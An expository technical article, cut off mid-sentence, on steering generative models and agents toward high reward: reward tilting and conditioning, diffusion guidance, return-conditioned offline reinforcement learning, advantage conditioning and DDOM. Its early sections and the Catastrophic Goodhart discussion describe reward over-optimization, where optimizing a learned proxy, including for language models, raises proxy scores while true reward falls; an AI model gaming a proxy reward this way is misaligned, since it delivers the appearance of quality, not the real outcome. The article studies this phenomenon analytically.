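# Steering a generative model toward high-reward outputs, and when this raises the reward of its samples

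## What it means to steer a generative model toward a reward

A generative model is a program that has learned from a large collection of examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as pictures, sentences, protein sequences or movement plans for a robot. Left alone, it produces each output x with some probability p(x), and these probabilities make up its *base distribution*. Users usually want an output with a particular property, such as a picture that fits a caption or a molecule that binds to a given protein, rather than a typical output. They can often express this goal as a *reward*, a number r(x) that measures how good an output x is. Steering is any method that shifts the model's outputs toward higher reward while keeping them plausible as outputs of that model.

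Steering methods usually optimize a substitute for the reward the user cares about. This *true reward* may be a person's judgement or a laboratory measurement, too slow and expensive to obtain for every sample. Practitioners therefore train a second network on a limited set of these judgements or measurements and use its predictions as a *proxy reward*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the gap between the two rewards in an experiment on language models. They replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this model, and then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

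*Reward over-optimization*, or reward hacking, is steering so hard that the proxy reward goes up while something else that matters goes down. In the language-model experiment, the true reward went down. In work on image models, the term often refers to a decline in something else. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) uses it for guided samples that score well but no longer look like anything the model learned to generate.

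### Conditioning and tilting

There are two ideal distributions that a steering method can aim at. To aim at the first, one needs data in which every item x carries a recorded reward y. The developer trains the model with y as an extra input, and the user later asks for a chosen value a, the *target reward*. If training has gone perfectly, the outputs follow the *reward-conditioned distribution* p(x | y = a), which is the distribution of those items in the data whose recorded reward equals a. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, set the problem up this way, with y equal to the true reward plus Gaussian noise. By Bayes' rule,

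p(x | y = a) ∝ p(x) · p(y = a | x),

so conditioning reweights the base distribution by how likely each output is to carry the label a.

The other aim needs no labels in the training data, only a reward function that someone can evaluate on outputs. The *reward-tilted distribution* is

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ), the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the base distribution, makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 nothing changes. At λ = 1, an output with one more unit of reward than another gains a factor of e, about 2.7, in relative probability. A large λ pushes hard, and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the risks of that as reward hacking and mode collapse, where a *mode* is a separate cluster of probability, such as one kind of picture, and collapse means that the samples lose most of their variety.

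Why an exponential, and not some other increasing function of the reward? The reason is an optimization problem. Measure how far a distribution q has moved from the base by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over draws from q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Now look for the q that maximizes

average reward under q − KL(q ‖ p)/λ.

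The solution is the tilted distribution p_λ. The logarithm of q(x)/p_λ(x) equals log(q(x)/p(x)) − λ r(x) + log Z(λ). Averaging this over q and rearranging shows that the objective equals (1/λ) log Z(λ) − KL(q ‖ p_λ)/λ. Only the second term depends on q, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when q = p_λ. Any other q falls short of the optimum by KL(q ‖ p_λ)/λ. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves both results this way for finite sets of outputs.

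Physicists know the exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. The result depends on using KL to measure closeness. In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out that no distance between distributions is canonical here, and that other choices lead to different targets and algorithms.

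Conditioning is a form of tilting. With Gaussian label noise of variance σ², the weight p(y = a | x) is proportional to exp(−(a − r(x))²/2σ²), so conditioning on y = a is the same as tilting with a different reward, which falls as r(x) moves away from the target a in either direction. Plain tilting always gives more weight to outputs with higher r(x).

### One example, both ways

Let the data be single numbers drawn from N(0,1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the reward be the number itself, r(x) = x. Each recorded label is the reward plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.25.

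Conditioning on a label of a gives another bell curve, with mean a/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8a and variance 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A user who asks for 2 therefore gets an average of 1.6. The 0.4 shortfall comes from noise in the labels, not from an error in the model. Most items labelled 2 have a lower true value and a label raised by noise, because true values near 2 are rarer than true values near 1.5. A user who asks for −1 gets an average of −0.8, which is worse than the unsteered average of 0, so conditioning can lower the reward as well as raise it.

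Tilting multiplies the bell curve's density, proportional to exp(−x²/2), by exp(λx). Completing the square turns the product into a constant times exp(−(x − λ)²/2). The tilted distribution is therefore N(λ,1), the same curve moved λ to the right with its width unchanged. Its KL divergence from the original is λ²/2.

| Distribution | Average reward | Variance | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 | 0 |
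| Conditioned on label −1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Conditioned on label 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.68 |
| Tilted, λ = 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.28 |

The distributions in the last two rows have the same average reward, 1.6, but the tilted one has a smaller KL divergence from the base. No other distribution can reach 1.6 with a smaller divergence than the tilt, because it would then score higher on the objective that the tilt maximizes. The conditioned distribution's divergence is 0.4 larger, but its samples are more consistent. They cluster around 1.6, while the tilted samples spread as widely as the original data. Whether that consistency is a gain depends on what the samples are for.

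### Where steering enters a diffusion model

Many of the methods in this field steer *diffusion models*, the dominant kind of generator for images and much used for molecules and proteins. During training, the developer takes a clean item x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ²) · ε,

where αₜ falls from 1 (clean) to 0 (nothing but noise) as t grows. A neural network learns to predict the added noise from xₜ. That turns out to be equivalent, up to scaling, to learning the *score function* ∇ log pₜ(x), the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, which points in the direction where noised data become denser fastest. To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, often hundreds, each following the score and adding a little fresh randomness. With an exact score and small enough steps, the result is a draw from the data distribution.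 Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, lay out this machinery in full.

To draw samples that satisfy a condition c, the sampler needs the conditional score ∇ log pₜ(x | c) in place of the ordinary one. The condition may be a class label, a caption or a target reward. Bayes' rule gives log pₜ(x | c) = log pₜ(x) + log pₜ(c | x) − log p(c), and the last term does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient:

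∇ log pₜ(x | c) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(c | x).

The conditional score is thus the base score plus a correction, called the *guidance* term, that pushes the sample toward satisfying the condition. Practitioners usually multiply this term by a number w, the *guidance scale*.

Two recipes for computing it dominate. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced classifier guidance as a way to trade diversity for image quality. It needs a separate classifier, trained on noised images, that estimates the probability of c given x. The sampler then follows

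∇ log pₜ(x) + w · ∇ log p_classifier(c | x, t).

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained a single network with the condition as an input and hid the condition on a random share of the training examples, so that the one network supplies both scores. By the Bayes split above, the difference between the two scores is the guidance term, and the sampler follows

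∇ log pₜ(x) + w · [∇ log pₜ(x | c) − ∇ log pₜ(x)].

In both formulas, w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 gives the exact conditional score, provided that the networks are exact. Above 1, the sampler overweights the condition, and which distribution it then samples from is a separate question. The convention for w varies between papers. Ho and Salimans write the combination as (1 + w) times the conditional score minus w times the unconditional score, so their w = 0 means plain conditioning and their values are one lower than those here. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) uses a single scale for both formulas.

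Tilting fits the same mould. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) writes the score of the noised tilted distribution as the base score plus

∇ log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ].

The expectation is over all the finished samples x₀ that the partly noised xₜ might become. In general, nobody can compute it exactly, and practical methods differ mostly in how they approximate it.

In the bell-curve example, all of these terms have closed forms. Noising N(0,1) this way leaves it N(0,1), so the base score is −x at every noise level, which pulls samples toward zero. The guidance term for tilting is λαₜ, which is 0 at the start of sampling and λ at the end. It is the same at every x, so it shifts the curve without narrowing it. For conditioning on a label of 2, the guidance term at the end of sampling is (2 − x)/0.25 = 4(2 − x), which pushes samples toward 2. Adding the base score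 gives 8 − 5x. This sum is zero at x = 1.6, the mean found earlier, and its slope is five times as steep as the base score's, so the variance falls to a fifth.

### When the average reward has to rise

For exact tilting, a larger λ can never lower the average reward. Write E_λ for the average under p_λ. Differentiating the logarithm of Z(λ) once brings down a factor of r(x):

d/dλ log Z(λ) = E_λ[r].

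Differentiating again gives E_λ[r²] − (E_λ[r])², the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. This is the rate at which the average reward changes with λ, and since a variance cannot be negative, the average never falls as λ increases. It stops rising only when all outputs with nonzero probability have the same reward. An appendix to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives this calculation and adds that the KL divergence grows at λ times the same variance. A small further gain in reward therefore increases the KL divergence by about λ times that gain, which is very little when λ is near zero and more as λ grows.

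The reward in this result is the function in the exponent, which in practice is the proxy. Differentiating the average true reward under a proxy tilt in the same way gives the *covariance* of the true and proxy rewards under the current tilted distribution, which can be positive or negative. The two rewards may be positively correlated across ordinary outputs but negatively correlated among the extreme ones that a large λ favours. Once the covariance becomes negative, further tilting lowers the average true reward, even though the tilting is exact.

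Conditioning has a matching result for the true reward, under stricter assumptions. Suppose the label is the true reward plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² that is independent of the item. Given a label of a, the probability that the true reward is ρ is proportional to P(ρ) · exp(−(a − ρ)²/2σ²), where P is the distribution of true rewards in the data. Expand the square. The part with a² does not involve ρ and drops out, which leaves

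P(ρ) · exp(−ρ²/2σ²) · exp((a/σ²) ρ).

The first two factors do not change with a, and the third is an exponential tilt by the true reward, of strength a/σ², so the earlier calculation applies. As the target a rises, the average true reward of items labelled a changes at a rate equal to the variance of their true reward divided by σ². A variance cannot be negative, so the average never falls. In the example the rate is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, the same slope as before. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021) also prove the identity for vectors in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, and credit its original form to Hatsell and Nolte.

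The guarantee depends on each of these assumptions. Gao and colleagues used a similar model of independent noise, in which the true reward must rise whenever the proxy does. But they had seen the true reward fall as the proxy rose, so they concluded that their proxies' errors were of a different kind or that something besides noise was involved. A learned proxy makes systematic errors, which can depend on what it scores. The guarantee also doesn't hold when the noise depends on the agent's action, as it does when the agent gambles.

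Selecting outputs for high proxy reward can fail to raise their true reward even when the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when we keep only outputs whose proxy reward, the true reward plus an independent error, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that enormous errors are not very rare, and the true reward has sufficiently lighter tails. A moderate threshold then raises the average true reward, but as the threshold increases without limit, the average falls back to its value without selection, because an extremely high score almost certainly comes from a huge error on an ordinary output. If the error is light-tailed and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

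Tilting also fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because the sum Z(λ) is then infinite for every positive λ and no tilted distribution exists. Kwa and colleagues show that, in this case, some distributions achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. They also examined two open reward models for language and found that the scores mostly resembled a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about today's proxies, though they add that the errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

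### Support, coverage and extrapolation

Both aims reweight the base distribution by multiplying p(x) by either exp(λ r(x)) or p(y = a | x), so an output with p(x) = 0 still has probability zero. The outputs with nonzero probability form the distribution's *support*, which for a model of photographs is roughly the set of realistic photographs. Therefore, neither the conditioned nor the tilted distribution can have an average reward above the best reward in the base distribution's support.

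A smaller example shows the ceiling on the average reward. Let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the reward again be x. Tilting gives an average reward of tanh(λ), which approaches 1 as λ grows but never reaches it. Conditioning on a label a with noise variance σ², a case that Dytso and colleagues work out, gives tanh(a/σ²). With σ² = 0.25, a target of 2 already gives an average just below 1, and so does a target of 5, because no item has a reward above 1. Without label noise, conditioning on 5 would be undefined, because no item could have that label.

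A trained network will produce an output when the user enters a target reward of 5. Beyond the best reward in the support, its output depends on *extrapolation*, the way the network happens to continue a pattern outside its data. The extrapolation may be good, but neither of the two monotonicity results gives any reason to expect that.

In practice, problems start well before the edge of the support, where data is sparse. *Coverage* is how much data there is in the region toward which the user steers. In the bell-curve example, the support has no edge, and the exact answer to a target of 5 is a valid distribution with mean 4. But only about four labels in a million exceed 5, so a training set of ten thousand examples almost certainly contains none, whereas nearly 4 percent of labels exceed 2. Chen and colleagues note that how high a target the user can sensibly choose depends heavily on coverage,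 and that a target far above what the data covers forces the model to extrapolate, which may reduce quality. The gap between the training data and the steered samples is called *distribution shift*. Steering is meant to produce some shift, but the shift also moves samples into regions where the score network and the proxy reward were trained on little data and may both be wrong.

Even with perfect networks and ample data, the sampler may miss its target for computational reasons. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards, so presumably no efficient algorithm can do it in the worst case. However, Moitra and colleagues identify a broad class of convex rewards, those that depend on only a few directions of x, for which it is enough to be able to sample tilts whose exponent is linear in x. Their earlier work showed that an algorithm can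 sample those linear tilts efficiently.

### Three claims that come apart

A claim that steering "works" may mean that the proxy reward rises, that the true reward rises, or that the samples follow the intended distribution. None of these guarantees the other two. Exact sampling from a proxy tilt follows the intended distribution and raises the proxy reward, but it can lower the true reward once the covariance between the two rewards turns negative. In the bell-curve example, a sampler that returned 1.6 every time would match the average reward of the tilt at λ = 1.6 but have none of its variety. A sampler can also miss its intended distribution and produce better outputs than exact sampling would.

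The claims also differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone can measure the proxy reward by running the reward function on the samples. Measuring the true reward requires human judges, an experiment, or a stand-in like the large reward model of Gao and colleagues. Testing whether samples follow the intended distribution requires knowing that distribution, which is easy for bell curves and nearly impossible for photographs, so most of the direct evidence on that claim comes from toy problems.

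## Agents told what return to achieve

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, to collect reward. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode is its *return*. The agent's *policy* is the probability of each action in each state. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a log of past episodes and cannot try actions itself. The policies that produced the log are often mediocre, and the developer wants one that does better.

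*Return-conditioned supervised learning* conditions an agent's actions on a target return. The developer labels each step in the log with its *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step onward, and trains a network to predict the logged action from the state and the label. To use the network, the user enters a high return, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target. If the user entered 100 and the agent has collected 30, the next input is 70. Bad episodes are also useful training data because they are correct examples of how to get a low return.

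Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, trace the idea to two lines of work from 2019, both for agents that were still gathering data. These were upside-down reinforcement learning, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues, and reward-conditioned policies, by Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine. In 2021 the Decision Transformer brought the idea to offline logs, using a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to process the history of states, actions and returns-to-go. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), then found that a plain two-layer network was competitive with the transformer on the tasks they tried, provided that they carefully tuned the network's size and regularization.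 Their reward-conditioned version takes the average future reward per step as its input instead of the sum.

### What the network learns, and a gamble

Let β be the policy that produced the log. With unlimited data and perfect training, the network learns the distribution of β's actions among the episodes that returned g. By Bayes' rule this is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P_β(g | s, a) / P_β(g | s).

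Conditioning on a target return g reweights the distribution of logged behaviour, just as any conditioning reweights its base distribution. An action's weight depends on how often a return of exactly g followed it, not on the action's average return.

An agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 5. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 2. Both actions appear equally often in the log.

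| Requested return | Action taken | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (copy the log) | Each half the time | 3.5 |
| 0 | Risky | 2 |
| 5 | Safe | 5 |
| 10 | Risky | 2 |

Only the risky action ever returned 10, so an agent told to achieve 10 always takes it, and its average return is lower than the average in the logged data. More data or a larger network would not help, since these figures already assume that the agent matches the intended distribution exactly.

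The earlier guarantee for conditioning fails here because it assumed that label noise is independent of the item, and in this example the noise depends on the action. The natural choice for an action's "true reward" is its average payoff, which makes the noise the payoff's deviation from that average. The safe action has no noise, and the risky action's noise is +8 with probability 0.2 and −2 with probability 0.8, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4. If Gaussian noise of that size affected both actions alike, conditioning on a label of 10 would make the safe action about 3.4 times as likely as the risky one, and the average return would rise to 4.3.

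This agent does well if the user knows to request 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which even the sensible request fails. The logged data contains three actions in equal numbers. One always returns 1. Another is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, because its losses are large. A third of the logged episodes that returned 1 took this gamble, so an agent asked for 1 also gambles a third of the time. Its average return is −0.17, while always choosing the safe action would return 1.

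### When the agent gets what the user requests

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent can fall short. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and make three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the logged episodes achieve the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε.
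- **Consistency.** The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

Under these assumptions,

target return − average return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

The left side is the *suboptimality*, the target reward minus the average true reward. The 1/α appears because a rare return is more likely to be the result of luck. If only a fraction α of episodes reach the target, and freak events happen with probability ε, then freak events may account for as much as ε/α of the episodes that the network is imitating.

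In a deterministic environment, ε is zero, so the bound is also zero. The agent then achieves exactly the requested return, as long as the log covers it, and a request for the best possible return gives an optimal policy. A little randomness quickly weakens the guarantee. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 10 steps, the bound is 1.2 out of a maximum return of 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 120, which is uninformative because the maximum return is 100.

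In general, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, as small counterexamples show. One is a more extreme version of the gamble above, with a choice between a certain return of 1 − ε and a return of 1 with probability ε. Another shows that a better target return isn't always available. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and every return is 0 or 1. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1, but the logged policy took the good action only a tenth of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes in the log. An agent asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, while an agent asked for 0 nearly always chooses the bad action. No other return occurs in the log, so no target gets the agent near the average of 0.9 that the good action would achieve.

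But the average reward in the log is only 0.18 in this example, so conditioning nearly triples it. The theorem compares the agent's return with its target, which is a stricter test than whether steering raised the reward at all.

The coverage problem can also arise in deterministic tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with H steps, in which the first action takes the agent either to a place where it can earn 1 per step or to one where it can earn 0.5. The logged policy rarely collects the reward in the better place and often does in the worse one. As a result, an agent asked for a return of any whole number k below H/2 favours the worse place by a factor of 2.5^k. It favours the better place only when asked for more than H/2, and at most one logged episode in 10^(H/2) returns that much, which is one in ten billion when H is 20.

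The same thing happened in a simulation. A point drifted at random around a plane with a goal region, where the reward was 1, surrounded by a ring where the reward was -1. Most episodes that reached the goal had spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare in the log, and the return-conditioned agents did not learn to achieve them. The agents did well when the reward instead rose smoothly toward the goal.

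The traditional alternative is *dynamic programming*, which estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It can learn from a log that covers the good individual steps, whereas return conditioning needs whole good episodes. It can also handle randomness, but in practice it is less stable to train. With only 25 human demonstrations of a pen-manipulation task, return conditioning beat one of the two dynamic programming methods it was compared with and roughly matched the other.

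### Requests beyond the best return in the log

The theorem does not cover targets that no logged episode reaches, but a user who hopes to beat the log will want to request one. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) varied the requested return and measured what the agent achieved. With RvS, the achieved return followed the request up to roughly the best return in the data, but could drop sharply beyond that, most clearly when the log consisted mainly of poor episodes. Diffusion planners behave similarly, with the achieved return falling once the target is raised past its best setting.

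*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for RvS that show how much its performance depends on the log. The tasks involve controlling simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark, where a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" logs come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" logs from the whole course of its training, and "medium-expert" logs from a mixture of medium and expert policies. The requested returns were about 70, 90 and 110 on the same scale.

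| Log | Score at request of 70 | At 90 | At 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

Where the log includes expert episodes, a higher request gives a higher score. Where it doesn't, each increase makes the agent worse.

The Decision Transformer is more stable than RvS when asked for a high return. When Nguyen and colleagues requested the expert's return on the HalfCheetah medium-replay log, the Decision Transformer scored 34.5, while RvS scored −0.4, slightly below a random policy. They suspected that the transformer was ignoring requested returns absent from its training data, which it can do because it receives the state and the return as separate inputs. When they merged the two into one input, performance dropped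 at high requested returns, much as it had with RvS. The original's stability therefore seems to come from ignoring the request, which prevents a collapse in performance but does not bring the agent closer to the requested return.

Their remedy trains RvS to show the same caution. It gives high-return episodes more weight and raises the return labels on roughly the best 5 percent, while still training the network to predict the original actions. Requesting too high a return then produces roughly the behaviour of the best logged episodes. Averaged over nine logs, RvS's score when conditioned on the expert's return rose from 64.6 to 76.5. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay log it rose from −0.4 to 40.4, a large improvement but still far short of the 100 requested.

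Missing the target matters more when the target is a limit. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents conditioned on both a reward and a safety cost, such as an allowance for collisions. Some agents incurred more cost than the user had specified and others far less, and the pattern varied from task to task. Under near-determinism, coverage and several regularity conditions, Wachi and colleagues prove that the gap between target and result is a small bias plus a random error that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of logged episodes n. This error varies smoothly with the target, so trials at a few targets help predict the error at nearby ones. Their method therefore calibrates the target by cautiously testing values in the real environment, rather than assuming the agent will meet whatever target it is given. This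 means the method is no longer purely offline.

### Removing luck from the label

ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, still conditions the agent on a return but changes how episodes are labeled. It sorts the logged episodes into clusters and labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. In the 5-or-10 gamble, the right clusters group episodes by action. Every risky episode is then labeled 2, whether or not it was lucky, and every safe one is labeled 5, so the agent has no episode labeled 10 to imitate.

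For longer tasks, a network has to find the clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help predict the next state once the state and action are known. The penalty removes information about luck. For example, it discourages grouping lucky gamblers together, because that cluster would reveal how the gamble turned out.

The theorem behind this covers any label, not only returns. With unlimited data and an exact fit, an agent reliably achieves a requested label if and only if the label carries no information about the environment's random outcomes beyond what the earlier states and actions already determine. Total return usually violates this condition in a random environment. The average return of a luck-free cluster satisfies it, but whether a trained network has found such clusters has to be tested. The theorem guarantees only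 that the agent will meet the request, not that its policy will be better than the best cluster.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their own gamble, Connect Four against a randomized opponent, and the puzzle game 2048. Scores are scaled so that the best possible average is 1. The Decision Transformer's best results were −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57, respectively, and ESPER's were 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81. CQL, a dynamic programming method, solved the gamble but scored lower than ESPER on Connect Four (0.61) and 2048 (0.70).

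### Joining the good parts of different episodes

Return conditioning can also fail to combine the best parts of different episodes, even when luck plays no part. Suppose two logged episodes pass through the same state halfway. The first earns 5 before that state and 2 after it, and the second earns 1 before and 5 after. Joining the first beginning to the second ending would earn 10. If the agent is told to achieve 7, it earns 5, has a remaining request of 2, and repeats the first episode's poor ending. No logged episode matches a request for 10.

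Liu and colleagues drop the consistency assumption. At every step, their method replaces the remaining request with the highest return-to-go logged for the current state. In the example, the request is 7 at the start and 5 at the halfway state, so the agent collects 10. When there are too many states to look up, a second network estimates a high quantile of the return-to-go, such as the 99th percentile.

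Liu and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as any return-conditioned policy with consistent requests. The theorem as stated does not mention determinism, but its proof relies on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result for deterministic environments, and the 5-or-10 gamble shows that this restriction is necessary. The highest recorded return in that example is 10, so the new rule always gambles and averages 2, while an ordinary return-conditioned policy asked for 5 gets 5. A further theorem covers random environments, but it shows only that the learned policy approaches the ideal version of this rule, which may itself be a bad policy. They acknowledge this and describe failure in random environments as an open problem for the whole approach.

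Even without randomness, the simple rule can miss the best combination of beginning and ending. If the first episode's ending earned 0 instead of 2, the episodes would total 5 and 6, so the agent would copy the second beginning and finish with 6. Relabeling the log before training fixes this. The program works backwards through each episode and raises a step's return-to-go whenever the step's reward plus the best return-to-go recorded from the next state is higher. The first beginning then has a label of 5 + 5 = 10, and the agent takes it. In a deterministic environment, H − 1 such passes lead to the best policy that uses only actions the log covers. Repeated this way, the procedure is close to dynamic programming.

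The measured gains vary by method and task. Averaged over nine D4RL logs of walking and running robots, the simple rule raised RvS's score from 58.2, with the best of the three fixed requests, to 66.9, but raised the Decision Transformer's only from 74.7 to about 76.4. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, and few logged episodes go the whole way. The medium mazes remained almost unsolved. RvS scored at most 0.2 out of 100 with a fixed request and at most 0.5 with the new rule, and the transformer version scored at most 3.4. A transformer method that includes dynamic programming scored 59.3 on one of these logs.

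Emmons and colleagues had much better results in the same family of mazes by conditioning on a location instead of a return, and outperformed every dynamic programming method in their comparison. Each logged episode is a successful example of reaching the locations it visited, which eases the coverage problem. However, the developer must know that the reward is for reaching a particular place.

### Conditioning on advantage

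Another way to account for luck is to label each action with its *advantage*, which measures how much better than usual the action is. Let Q(s, a) be the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the logged policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the logged policy's actions in that state. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In the 5-or-10 gamble, V is 3.5, so the safe action has an advantage of +1.5 and the risky one −1.5. Conditioning on a positive advantage selects the safe action and earns 5.

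Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that this works in general. Take any bounded, non-negative function f that never decreases, and reweight the logged policy β by it:

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) · f(A(s, a)).

Even without determinism, the new policy's average return is at least that of β. In any state, the average of Q under the new policy exceeds V by the covariance of Q and f(A) under β, divided by the average of f(A). Within one state, Q and A differ only by a constant, so f(A) never falls as Q rises, and the covariance cannot be negative. The new policy's choice is therefore at least as good on average as β's in every state, and the policy improvement theorem extends this from one choice to the whole episode.

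Conditioning on a return lacks this guarantee because P_β(g | s, a), the weight it puts on an action, need not increase with Q. The exception is a task whose return is either 0 or 1. The probability of a return of 1 then equals Q, so conditioning on a return of 1 satisfies the theorem, however random the environment is. This is why conditioning raised the average from 0.18 to 0.5 in the earlier counterexample. Frans and colleagues use a similar argument for goals, where an action's weight is its chance of reaching the goal.

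The guarantee compares the new policy only with β, so that policy may still be far from optimal. It also assumes true advantages and exact sampling. In practice, a network estimates the advantages from the log, so they are a proxy reward. Using these estimates as labels instead of returns replaces errors due to luck with the network's systematic errors.

Frans and colleagues implement the idea with classifier-free guidance. The condition is that an action's estimated advantage is at least zero, and w is again the guidance scale. In the exact theory, w should make no difference, because the weight f is either 0 or 1 and raising it to the power w leaves it unchanged. Yet they found that values above 1 often improved performance. On some tasks performance declined at high w, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. The gain from raising w must come from something the theorem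 leaves out, such as errors in the network or in the guided sampling.

Their method matched or beat the other ways of using the same value estimates on 13 of 17 simulated tasks, though they chose w separately for each task. When the condition was a goal, they used w = 3 throughout. Compared with plain conditioning, the success rate rose from 13 to 37 percent for moving a cube using camera images and from 4 to 30 percent in a giant maze. Performance on a few other tasks got slightly worse.

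Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied advantage conditioning to real robots in *π\*0.6*. Their model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. The model receives the estimated advantage of each action as a short text input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The robots then attempt the task, people judge whether each attempt succeeded, and the team adds the attempts to the log and retrains both networks on it. Human operators sometimes step in to correct mistakes, and their corrections always count as positive.

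The final model had more than twice as many successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso as the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and roughly half the failure rate. These gains can't be credited to conditioning alone, because the final model also had new robot data and human corrections. Two experiments on folding T-shirts and shorts are more informative. In the first, two rounds of practice without any corrections raised successes per hour by 50 percent. In the second, Amin and colleagues gave the final model's training data to two other learning methods, one that weights each example by its advantage and one based on the common algorithm PPO, and both did far worse. This is good evidence that conditioning itself helps, though only on one task.

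Amin and colleagues run their robots at w = 1 by default and warn that a large guidance scale can push actions to the edge of their possible range and make the robot aggressive. They prefer to raise the advantage an action needs to count as positive. The theorem still applies, because a yes-or-no label with a higher threshold still never decreases as the advantage rises. But too high a threshold would leave few positive examples to learn from.

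## Diffusion models asked for designs better than their data

*Offline design* involves only one decision, unlike the long series made by the agents in the last section. A team has a fixed set of designs, such as DNA sequences, molecules or robot bodies, with a measured score for each. New measurements are too slow or expensive to make during the search, so the team works from these records and then submits a small batch of proposals, typically 128 or 256. The aim is to find a design that scores higher than the best one in the set.

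*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into forward and inverse ones. A forward method trains a proxy reward on the data and searches for designs that the proxy scores highly, often by following its gradient. This tends to find designs that the proxy overrates. An inverse method trains a generative model that takes a design's score as an input, then generates designs with that input set high, much like a return-conditioned agent in a one-step task.

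Luck matters less here than it did for the gambling agents, because a design usually gets about the same score each time it is evaluated. The difficulty is that a proposal can beat the best design in the data only if the network or the sampler departs from the ideal conditional distribution.

### How DDOM works

*Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover, 2023) introduced an inverse method called denoising diffusion optimization models (DDOM). Its core is an ordinary diffusion model conditioned on the design's score. DNA letters must be converted to continuous numbers before the model can use them.

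DDOM gives high-scoring designs more weight in training. It sorts the data by score into bins of equal width and multiplies the loss for every design in bin i by

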